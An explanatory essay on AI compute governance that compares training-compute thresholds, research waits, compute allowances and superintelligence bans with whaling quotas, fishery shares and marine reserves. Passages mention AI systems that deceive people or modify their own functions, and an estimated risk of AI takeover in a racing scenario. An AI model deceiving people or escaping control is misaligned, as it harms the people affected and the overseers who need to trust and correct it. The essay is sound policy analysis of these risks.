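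Much of the draft's wording is meant to stop developers from avoiding its limits by changing how they train. It counts any process that adjusts a model's weights as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links or work together over a network. Because chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

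These thresholds are far below the amounts of compute developers already use. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 38 times the prohibited amount in 2024, and on Epoch AI's estimate Grok 4 used 500 times as much. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its economical training, used three times as much. GPT-3, from 2020, would fall in the monitored band. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so the agreement would not try to stop people from running those models, only from making large modifications to them.

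They set the line this low mainly because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a line set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Training methods also keep improving, so 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model by the time an agreement took effect. And they want to stop before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, since limits on training would then no longer be enough. The monitored band serves partly as an early warning, because inspectors could test mid-sized models to see how quickly methods were improving despite the rules.

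The chip limit follows from the FLOP limits. An H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that, about 5 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen of them would reach the monitored band in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 1.25 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 14\ \text{days}.$$

Sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times as long as they would take to reach 10²². Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and so get two years for 10²⁴ and 7.3 days for 10²². On either assumption, the owner of an unregistered cluster could enter the monitored band within weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited one. Reaching 10²⁴ in a month would take about 770 H100s at the slower speed. At that speed, a run as large as Grok 4's would take sixteen H100s about two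 thousand years.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A lower limit would leave less room for hidden training, but Scher and colleagues think that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, while sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find. They say the limit might still have to fall to eight H100s.

Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would give up many useful models for very little safety if models become dangerous only at 10²⁸, and a ban at 10²⁶ would offer no protection if better methods make 10²⁵ dangerous within a few years. They accept that their plan would forgo benefits, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well below the 10% they use in their argument could reasonably want a much higher line,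 or none.

The draft also makes its thresholds easier to change than the naval limits were. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to consent to keep the change. The naval powers took eight years to close the cruiser gap, and giving each country a veto could cause similar delays if one of them was benefiting from a gap.

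### Limiting how fast models build their successors

A cap on training runs would leave much of recursive self-improvement unrestricted. Anthropic CEO Amodei wants to limit its speed by legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

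There is some evidence that models are already speeding up AI research. Using internal information from Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow it down.

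Making a company wait before it uses a new model for research delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. As an invented example, suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and a company using it immediately would finish the next model in 120 days. Each day of waiting then delays the next model by a third of a day, so a 14-day wait adds about five days and a 90-day wait adds 30 days, or 25%. If research were fast enough to finish the next model in 30 days, a company under a 90-day wait would do all the work with the old model and take 45 days, or 50% longer. A fixed wait therefore lengthens development by a larger percentage when development is fast.

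Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let progress accelerate dramatically. Developers could also get around the rule by using a nearly finished version of a model while the final version was still in training, or by falsely claiming that a model didn't advance the frontier. A regulator would need to see internal records to catch either.

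The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report from a Greek technology site, describes the other four:

- risk assessments that cover training and use inside a company as well as release to the public;
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations;
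- evaluators inside companies, with access like that of employees;
- pacing, which would allow the blocking of training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds without matching progress on safeguards.

Only the wait and the pacing rule directly limit the rate of development. The other measures would mostly supply the information needed to apply those two, though Common Dreams reports that the government could also block a model that failed its tests. Amodei wants these rules to be a federal minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the risk assessments would have much effect, because a company could write one to satisfy the law without being candid. It notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

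Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one by one. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might continue dangerous development with official approval. Scher and colleagues start from the same problem and conclude that a crude limit on computation is safer than a test.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, likes many of the proposals but questions whether Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, an industry draft from October, contained none of these proposals. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

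### Where training compute misleads

Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Across generations, models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. But Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for fixed thresholds to work well.

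Further training of an existing model can add a lot of ability with little computation. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by adding reinforcement learning and other training to the base version of V3. DeepSeek reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. R1 scored 80% on a difficult American school mathematics contest on which V3 had scored 39%. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the extra training used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, only twice what Scher and colleagues would allow for an existing model. A team that found a way to do the same work with half the computation could do it legally, if inspectors approved its methods.

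Developers can also use more computation when they run a model. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length, or attempt it many times and choose among the answers. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an abstract puzzle test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in a low-compute setting and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. A cap on training would have treated both settings the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the growth of such techniques could weaken their proposed agreement, but think it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

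Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually larger one, takes even less compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The distilled model scored 73% on the same mathematics contest, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the smaller model had reached only 47%. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the model saw each one three times, the training would take less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token, which is too little to require reporting under the draft agreement.

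Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has, so it is a smaller problem for a limit that takes effect before dangerous models exist. A later limit would have to account for copies that take little computation to make. R1's later training is harder to dismiss as a problem, because the extra computation produced new ability.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers in AI governance, argued in 2024 that training compute works best as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, with tests of those models then determining what precautions they need. LawAI defended thresholds more generally in comments on a draft report for California, arguing that the law needs a specific number even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour rather than 66.

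The filter argument gives less support to a halt, because tests can correct a filter's mistakes only after someone has trained the model, and by then the halt has failed.

### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws set much higher thresholds than Scher and colleagues do, and they impose duties on developers who cross them instead of banning the training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above the same threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

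Some of these rules already count computation beyond the original training run. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. The European Commission's guidelines also count computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of distillation. Neither counts the computation customers use to run a finished model.

Lawmakers have also combined compute with other measures. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk after considering its abilities and number of users, and a developer above that line can argue that its model isn't one. Biden's order set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature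 first passed it in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) proposes two levels, with basic reports from 10²⁵ FLOP and full transparency from 10²⁶.

These combinations help a regulator find risky models that a single number would miss and exempt some harmless ones. But a company can dispute a test of its model's abilities more easily than a count of its chips and hours, and it can arrange its corporate structure to stay below a revenue threshold.

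California's recent history suggests that politicians accept a crude measure more readily when it triggers lighter obligations. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a cost of $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Newsom objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the FLOP threshold but mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

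The rules for chips differ even more. Biden's order asked companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, while Scher and colleagues would register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Their proposed ban on superintelligence could fail because of one hidden site, whereas a reporting rule can miss a medium-sized cluster without much harm.

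## Quotas: setting a total and dividing it

The designers of a quota have to decide how large the total should be and how to divide it. Science can inform the size of the total, but dividing it is mostly a matter of bargaining. Negotiators often settle both at once, and a total that satisfies everyone's claims is likely to be too high. The Antarctic whaling quota is the classic example.

### The blue whale unit

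In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed more than 40,000 whales in the Antarctic, mainly for oil that went into soap and margarine. They produced so much oil that its price fell sharply. In 1932 the companies, nearly all Norwegian or British, agreed to limit the catch and gave each expedition a quota that it could sell. They compared species by oil yield, so one blue whale unit meant one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

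In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt describes such agreements as attempts to protect profits and keep out newcomers, usually presented as conservation. Holt was a fisheries scientist who took part in the later negotiations and a prominent opponent of commercial whaling. Germany and Japan, both newcomers, sent fleets anyway, and in 1937–38 the catch reached 46,000 whales.

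Governments kept the unit when they created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty. They set the annual limit at 16,000 units, a figure that three scientists had suggested without knowing how many whales there were. The treaty also barred the commission from allocating quotas to particular ships or fleets, so every ship's catch counted against the same total.

Ships reported their catches each week to an office in Norway, which estimated when the fleets would reach the limit and closed the season on that date. Any whale that one crew spared would go to another, so companies sent more and faster boats. Between 1949–50 and 1951–52 the number of catcher boats rose from 216 to 270, although the limit stayed the same. In 1955–56 the fleets took nearly 15,000 units in 58 days, about a month less than the rules allowed.

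The unit was especially bad for blue whales. One blue whale counted as much toward the limit as two fin whales, but the crew had to chase only one animal. Crews had no reason to spare blue whales as they became rare, and the more numerous fin whales kept the fleets in business long after there were too few blue whales to support them. Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. The commission called this impractical and kept the unit until 1972.

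In 1958 the five countries that whaled from factory ships began to negotiate national shares outside the commission. The Soviet Union's reported catch was about 10% of the total, but it obtained 20% because it was investing heavily in new ships. The Netherlands had only one factory ship, so it could not shrink its fleet and wanted a guaranteed number of whales. Norway and the Netherlands left the commission for a time during the dispute, and in 1960 the other members suspended the overall limit to make it easier to agree on shares. The five countries signed an agreement in 1962. The next season the limit was back at 15,000 units of whales, but they could find only 11,306.

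In 1963 a scientific panel that included Holt reported that whalers could sustainably kill about 5,000 fin whales a year, or 2,500 units, and that blue whales and humpbacks needed complete protection. The commission set the limit at 10,000 units. By 1969–70 the limit had fallen to 2,700 units (Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, *International Whaling Statistics No. LXVI*, 1970), but only Japan, the Soviet Union and Norway still shared it. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the number of Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in 1973.

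Even a secure national share may not give a country enough reason to protect its future whale catch, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s. If a whale population grows by 4% a year and money invested elsewhere earns 8%, the owner of a secure share makes more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds. Salvesen, the largest British whaling company, wound down its fleet over about seven years and put the profits into road haulage. False reporting made things worse, since the Soviet fleet was taking about 30% of the true catch in years when it reported 20%.

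### Individual shares in fisheries

Many fish populations grow faster than whale populations, so their owners have more reason to wait to harvest them. Since the late 1970s, a growing number of fisheries have replaced the shared total with individual transferable quotas. Each quota holder gets a percentage of the year's total and can catch it at any time in the season, lease it or sell it.

Suppose two boat owners may catch 100 tonnes of fish between them, and fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. Each can catch one tonne a day, or three with a faster engine that costs $20,000 a season. Under this shared total, if only one owner buys the engine, that owner catches 75 tonnes and earns $55,000 after paying for it, while the other catches 25 tonnes and earns $25,000. The second owner then does better by buying an engine too, because each would catch 50 tonnes and earn $30,000 after paying for the engine.

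| | Catch per boat | Earnings per boat | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, no new engines | 50 tonnes | $50,000 | 50 days |
| Shared total, both buy engines | 50 tonnes | $30,000 | 17 days |
| Individual shares of 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes | $50,000 | 50 days |

With individual shares, neither boat can catch more by going faster, so neither buys an engine. The total catch is 100 tonnes in every case. Individual shares therefore save money, but they help the fish only if they also lead to a lower total or better compliance.

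Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, looked for such an effect in 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous peak. About 27% of the world's fisheries met that definition in 2003. The 121 fisheries with individual transferable quotas had about half the collapse rate of the others.

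Most early adopters of these quotas were in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which might have managed their fish well without them. Costello, Gaines and Lynham therefore matched fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species, and separately examined how each fishery changed after adopting quotas. In the matched comparisons, each additional year under quotas lowered the collapse rate by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, roughly cancelling the annual rise elsewhere. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

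Catch is an imperfect measure of the number of fish, because it also falls when regulators cut the total to let a stock recover. The bigger problem is that individual quotas need an enforced total, which many of the world's fisheries lacked, so some of the apparent benefit of dividing the catch may come from limiting it. Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* that later studies had both supported and challenged the original result.

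One challenge came from Timothy Essington, who examined 15 North American programmes in 2010. He found that individual quotas and similar schemes made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year, but had no clear effect on the average size of fish populations. Many of the fisheries he used for comparison also limited the total catch, so his result probably reflects the effect of dividing the total more than the effect of setting one.

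The evidence that individual shares slow the race to fish is stronger. In 2017, Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that adopted shares with similar ones that had not, before and after the change, and reported that shares lengthened fishing seasons. In Alaska's halibut fishery, an extreme case, the main areas opened for only two or three days a year before 1995, and crews went out whatever the weather. Under individual quotas, the season lasted about eight months.

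Essington found that discard rates fell on average, although critics had also worried that fishers would throw back small or cheap fish to save their quota for more valuable ones. The rates may have fallen because crews had more time to avoid unwanted fish and many programmes put observers on board.

Concentration is harder to avoid, since trading is meant to move quotas to the most profitable boats. The Alaskan halibut fleet shrank by more than half, even though the rules limited how much quota one person could own. Tighter limits can preserve more small owners, but they reduce the savings.

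Individual shares also don't stop politicians from setting the total too high. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that European ministers set fishing limits about 20% above scientific advice on average between 2001 and 2015. Supporters of transferable quotas reply that owners have a reason to accept cuts, because a share is worth more when the stock is healthy. That seems plausible for fast-growing fish, but the same incentive didn't prevent whalers from depleting whale stocks.

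### Allowances for computing power

A government could limit total AI computing by limiting how many chips factories make. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include chip production limits and quotas on compute use in a plan to stop large training runs. Most of them are independent researchers, and one works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. A production limit alone would let the world's stock of chips keep growing until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. It would also leave the distribution of chips to the market, where the richest companies could outbid everyone else.

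Tradable allowances would let regulators control both the total and its initial division. There seems to be no detailed published design for compute, but in a simple version, a regulator might issue 1,000 allowances a year, each covering 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and developers would have to surrender them as they train. The year's total would be 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for two runs the size of Grok 4. Under a shared quota, developers would have to rush to train before others used up the total, but allowances would remove that pressure.

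Compute allowances, unlike fish quotas, become more dangerous when one owner collects them. A tonne of cod does the same damage to the stock whoever catches it, but a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP probably produces a far more capable model than a thousand runs of 10²⁴. A trading scheme would therefore also need to cap the compute used in each run. Without trading, though, a small share might be useless. If ten developers received 100 allowances each, none could repeat a run like Grok 4's, which would need about 500. The Dutch had a similar problem with their one factory ship.

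The regulator would also need something like the blue whale unit to compare different uses of computing power. Reinforcement learning can add more capability per FLOP than pretraining, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. If both counted equally against an allowance, developers would choose whichever added more capability, much as the whalers preferred blue whales. A regulator could count each FLOP of reinforcement learning more heavily, but the right weighting would change as methods improved.

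Even good individual shares would not end the race in AI. A fishing crew gains little by going faster once its catch is guaranteed, but an AI company with guaranteed computing power still wants to build the best model first. It would compete harder on training methods, which are less visible than the new boats that fishing crews buy.

The owner of a fish quota can also expect larger catches if the stock recovers, but a compute allowance doesn't grow when AI becomes safer unless the rules tie the total to safety. Its owner might still support a tight total, because scarcity would raise the allowance's price. Owners who did would be powerful defenders of the regime, but they might also oppose raising the total after the danger had passed.

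The total would be harder to set than a fishery's catch limit. Biologists can survey a fish stock and adjust the next year's limit, although they often get it wrong. An AI regulator would have no such survey and could not undo a mistake by issuing fewer allowances the following year.

### Limiting research within each company

Some proposals would let companies keep all their chips but restrict how they use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the July staff statement, sets out four tentative options for the American government. The simplest, which the group would treat as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers.

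Under the second option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the figures, but they would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety, which is often unclear. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety portion, so if a company used it to improve its models, rivals could copy the advances. Too much openness could make the safety research less useful, since companies might keep their best methods out of it. The group therefore suggests starting the safety requirement at about 5% and adjusting the rules before raising it.

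Companies could also get around the rule through their customers, who might generate training data with a model and sell it back to the model's developer. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use. It would also have the government measure the capabilities of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if they improved too quickly.

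Those adjustments are essential because a percentage limit does not set a total. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, cutting capabilities research from 64% of computing power to 5% would reduce the computing power it uses by a factor of about 13. But if the company's chip supply grew tenfold every two years, as 2025 forecasts expected for the world as a whole, capabilities research would use as much computing power as before the cut after about two years and three months. Money from the extra customers could help pay for the new chips.

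The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. AI Futures Project expects this option to allow faster progress than the computing percentages at first, but slower progress later, when AI is doing more of the research. The public would also probably get new models before companies used them to build successors. The group recommends either this rule or the percentages.

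AI Futures Project would prefer the fourth option if the government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would require companies to keep that risk below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, or use a slower but safer method without breaching a fixed schedule. The group admits that 1% is enormous by aviation standards. In its example, though, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and the threshold reduces this to about 40%.

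A limit for each company leaves the total risk open too. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 42\%.$$

With a fourth company, it would be more than half. To hold the total steady, the government would have to lower every company's threshold whenever a new company reached the frontier.

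Risk estimates are also easier to manipulate than chip counts. AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors for favourable results, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. It considers fixed percentages safer in this respect, because the same numbers would apply to every frontier company.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also favours moving resources away from dangerous research, but it is less sure that the government should slow AI at all. In the first of two essays for the institute, Fist and Khan cite a METR estimate that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They think it is unclear how much this would speed up progress, since shortages of computing power or data might limit it. They also give weight to the benefits a slowdown could delay, including new medicines.

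In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. Once the research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Customers could keep using today's models, and might get more capacity. The institute prefers this to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, which it fears could follow a public backlash.

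The institute wants any intervention to be worth having even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. It also wants to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations, such as better reporting on automated research and work on verification.

The institute's approach costs less than a cap if the danger is exaggerated. But a company that expects a decisive advantage from automated research may continue anyway, turning down a subsidy or paying a tax. In that case the government would need a requirement like the AI Futures percentages, or much larger incentives.

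### Who gets the allowances

The easiest way to start a quota is to give established users shares based on their past use, because they then have less reason to oppose it. Iceland did this in 1984, when it divided its cod quota among boats according to their catches over the previous three years. The government later refused a quota to two fishermen, who complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them by giving the original owners a permanent privilege. Its findings do not bind governments, and Iceland kept the system.

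Basing AI allowances on past use would give the largest shares to the companies that had trained the largest models, even though training them might be what led governments to act. Companies that expected the quota would also have a reason to train more before it began. A regulator could reduce that incentive by using records from before anyone proposed the scheme. Equal shares for every company would help smaller developers, but a large developer could split itself into several companies to collect several shares.

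The percentage rules have a similar bias. If each company may use five percent of its chips for research, one with a million chips gets 50,000 and a rival with 200,000 gets 10,000. The rival could still catch up by buying chips or finding better methods, but that would be harder than under an equal allowance. A young company with no product would have to find customers quickly or leave most of its chips idle.

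States would probably argue over the same choices. An allocation based on past training would favour the United States and, like the naval ratios of 1922, preserve the existing balance of power by treaty. China could argue, as the Soviet Union did over whaling, that its share should reflect what it is building. Equal national shares would give China room to catch up, which many American politicians would find hard to accept. Countries with no frontier developer might ask for allowances to save or sell, since they too would bear some of the risk.

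A purely American quota would not cover Chinese developers, much as the early whaling agreements did not cover Germany and Japan. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and it would let American companies speed up again if they were about to lose the lead.

Even companies that dislike limits could profit from them. Norway kept its claim to a share of the whale catch after it stopped using all of it, then sold shares to Japan along with ageing ships, though Japan eventually wanted only the shares. When the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, governments gave power companies most of their allowances free. The companies raised electricity prices to reflect the allowances' market value and made billions of euros in extra profit. Free compute allowances could similarly enrich the leading AI companies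 and make it harder for others to challenge them.

This is a serious objection to compute quotas, especially for people who count extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI. Some supporters of a pause may accept this drawback because a few large developers are easier to monitor than many small ones. Percentage rules would create a smaller windfall. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers start with 19% of the company's computing power, so a 70% minimum would more than triple the amount available to them and probably lower prices. But lower prices could hurt smaller companies whose business is running models for others.

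Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their carbon allowances, mainly at auction. Auctioning compute allowances would give their scarcity value to the public, and short expiry dates would stop early winners from keeping them forever. The richest companies could still outbid newcomers. A regulator could limit how much each company may hold, as Alaska does for halibut, but a limit low enough to make room for many companies might leave none of them with enough compute for a frontier training run.

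## Closed areas and research reserves

A quota works only if somebody counts what each boat catches. A no-take marine reserve, where nobody may fish, is easier to police. Skippers can see the boundary on a chart or satellite display, and an inspector who finds a boat hauling nets inside it doesn't need to weigh or identify the fish.

Fish inside a reserve live longer and grow larger, and large females lay far more eggs than small ones. One 30-kilogram cod produces more eggs than twenty-eight cod of 2 kilograms each. Some adults later swim out and currents carry the young further, an effect fisheries scientists call spillover, so boats outside may recover part of the catch they lost to the closure. After the United States expanded a huge reserve around the north-western Hawaiian Islands in 2016, Sarah Medoff, John Lynham and Jennifer Raynor found that catch rates for yellowfin tuna near its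 edge rose by 54%. The benefit to whole populations of wide-ranging fish is more doubtful. John Hampton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that large Pacific reserves did very little for skipjack and bigeye tuna overall.

### Which marine reserves work

*Global Conservation Outcomes Depend on Marine Protected Areas with Five Key Features* (Edgar et al., 2014) compared underwater surveys of fish in 87 protected areas with surveys of fished coasts. Five features predicted success: a ban on all fishing, good enforcement, an age of more than ten years, an area of more than 100 square kilometres, and isolation by deep water or sand, which keeps fish from leaving. The benefits rose exponentially with the number of features.

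Protected areas with four or five features had twice as many species of large fish per survey as fished areas, five times the weight of large fish and fourteen times the weight of sharks. But 59% of the protected areas had only one or two features, and Edgar and colleagues could not distinguish these ecologically from fished sites. Mongabay (2014) reported that Trevor Willis, a co-author, concluded that conservation requires a complete, enforced fishing ban. A critic quoted by OpenChannels, a website about ocean management, objected that a protected area can achieve its goals without ending all fishing.

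The comparison may also overstate how well the best reserves work. Isolated reserves tend to be far from people, so they probably had more sharks to begin with. In a 2018 study of nearly 1,800 tropical reefs, Joshua Cinner and colleagues found almost no chance of meeting a top predator near dense human populations, even in reserves where people obeyed the rules. Other research supports the emphasis on enforcement. David Gill and colleagues reported in 2017 that fish populations had benefited in 71% of the 218 protected areas they examined, and that the effects were 2.9 times as large in areas with enough staff.

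Many marine protected areas provide little protection. Manuel Dureuil and colleagues found commercial trawling in well over half of the 727 European areas they studied, and it was at least 1.4 times as intense inside as outside. Much of it was legal because governments had drawn boundaries without banning trawling within them.

Even a real closure may just move the fishing elsewhere. In early 2001 the European Union closed a large part of the North Sea for about ten weeks to protect spawning cod. Trawlers moved to other areas, including seabed they had rarely disturbed before. A closure can also increase fishing before it begins. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, announced well in advance that it would close the waters around the Phoenix Islands. Grant McDermott and colleagues used satellite data to show that boats more than doubled their fishing there before the ban took effect in 2015.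 The extra fishing equalled the amount the ban would prevent in a year and a half. In 2021 Kiribati decided to reopen the area, partly for the income from fishing licences.

Developers who expect a ban on advanced AI training could rush to train models before it takes effect, as can happen with an expected quota, and they would still have those models afterward.

### The Antarctic mining ban

A government can avoid much of this resistance by closing an area before anyone depends on it. In 1991 the countries that manage Antarctica agreed to an environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty that bans all activity relating to mineral resources there, except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998. No company was mining the continent, where ice covers nearly all the rock and is often kilometres thick.

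Antarctic Treaty members originally planned to regulate mining rather than ban it. In 1977 they agreed to hold back from mineral exploration while they negotiated rules, a suspension that Herzog and Parson count among their twelve moratoria. By 1988 they had a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France refused to accept it the following year, after shipping accidents in Antarctica and Alaska had drawn attention to oil spills. The convention never took effect, and members negotiated the ban in its place.

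People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but it has no expiry date. Until then, the treaty's voting members can change it only unanimously. From January 2048, any of them can call a conference to review it, and several conditions protect the ban even then:

- a change needs the support of a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991;
- it takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting members ratify it, including every one of those 26;
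- the ban stays in place unless a binding set of rules for mining is already in force.

Each of the 26 states therefore keeps a veto, and the only way around it is to leave the protocol. Any state may do so with two years' notice if a conference adopts a change that does not take effect within three years. A state that leaves this way could be free to mine in about 2053.

The exception for research is already causing trouble. Russia's state geological company has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for years, and in 2020 it announced an estimate of about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Russia calls the work scientific. The same seismic data can show how a continent formed or where to drill, so inspectors can't tell from the equipment whether a survey is for science or for drilling. Members also disagree about conservation at sea. They created a large marine reserve in the Ross Sea in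 2016, but only for 35 years, and Russia and China have since blocked proposals for others.

The mining ban has held for nearly three decades, but mining there would probably have lost money throughout, so it is unclear whether the ban would hold if mining became profitable.

### Superintelligence bans, red lines and ceilings

Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban on it, like the Antarctic mining ban, would not take away a product that any company already sells. But AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more capable models, and their investors have far more at stake than mining companies had in Antarctica.

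Sanders and Casar's bill would close this domain permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, defined superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could be easily modified to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording could arguably have covered models already on sale. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general level of capability.

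The Future of Life Institute's petition sets a higher threshold, describing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A model that is better than a typical professional in most fields but worse than the best ones would not meet the petition's definition. It might still be illegal under the bill, depending on whether "human performance" means a typical person's or an expert's.

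The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing advanced models, and get its approval before releasing them. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

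The list of precursors would act as a buffer zone by stopping development before a model reached the level that people fear. But a buffer can also cover a lot of ordinary activity. Existing models can deceive people in some circumstances, so a literal reading of the list could outlaw them too. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The department would need to decide how much deception, or help with a weapon, counts as a precursor.

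*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Persuasion, objects that AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. A ban on the underlying ability would prevent both. The loss would be serious if dangerous and beneficial research need equally capable models, but smaller if specialised models, or general ones below the limit, could do most of the medical work.

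Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. President Trump, who opposes sweeping oversight, could also veto it.

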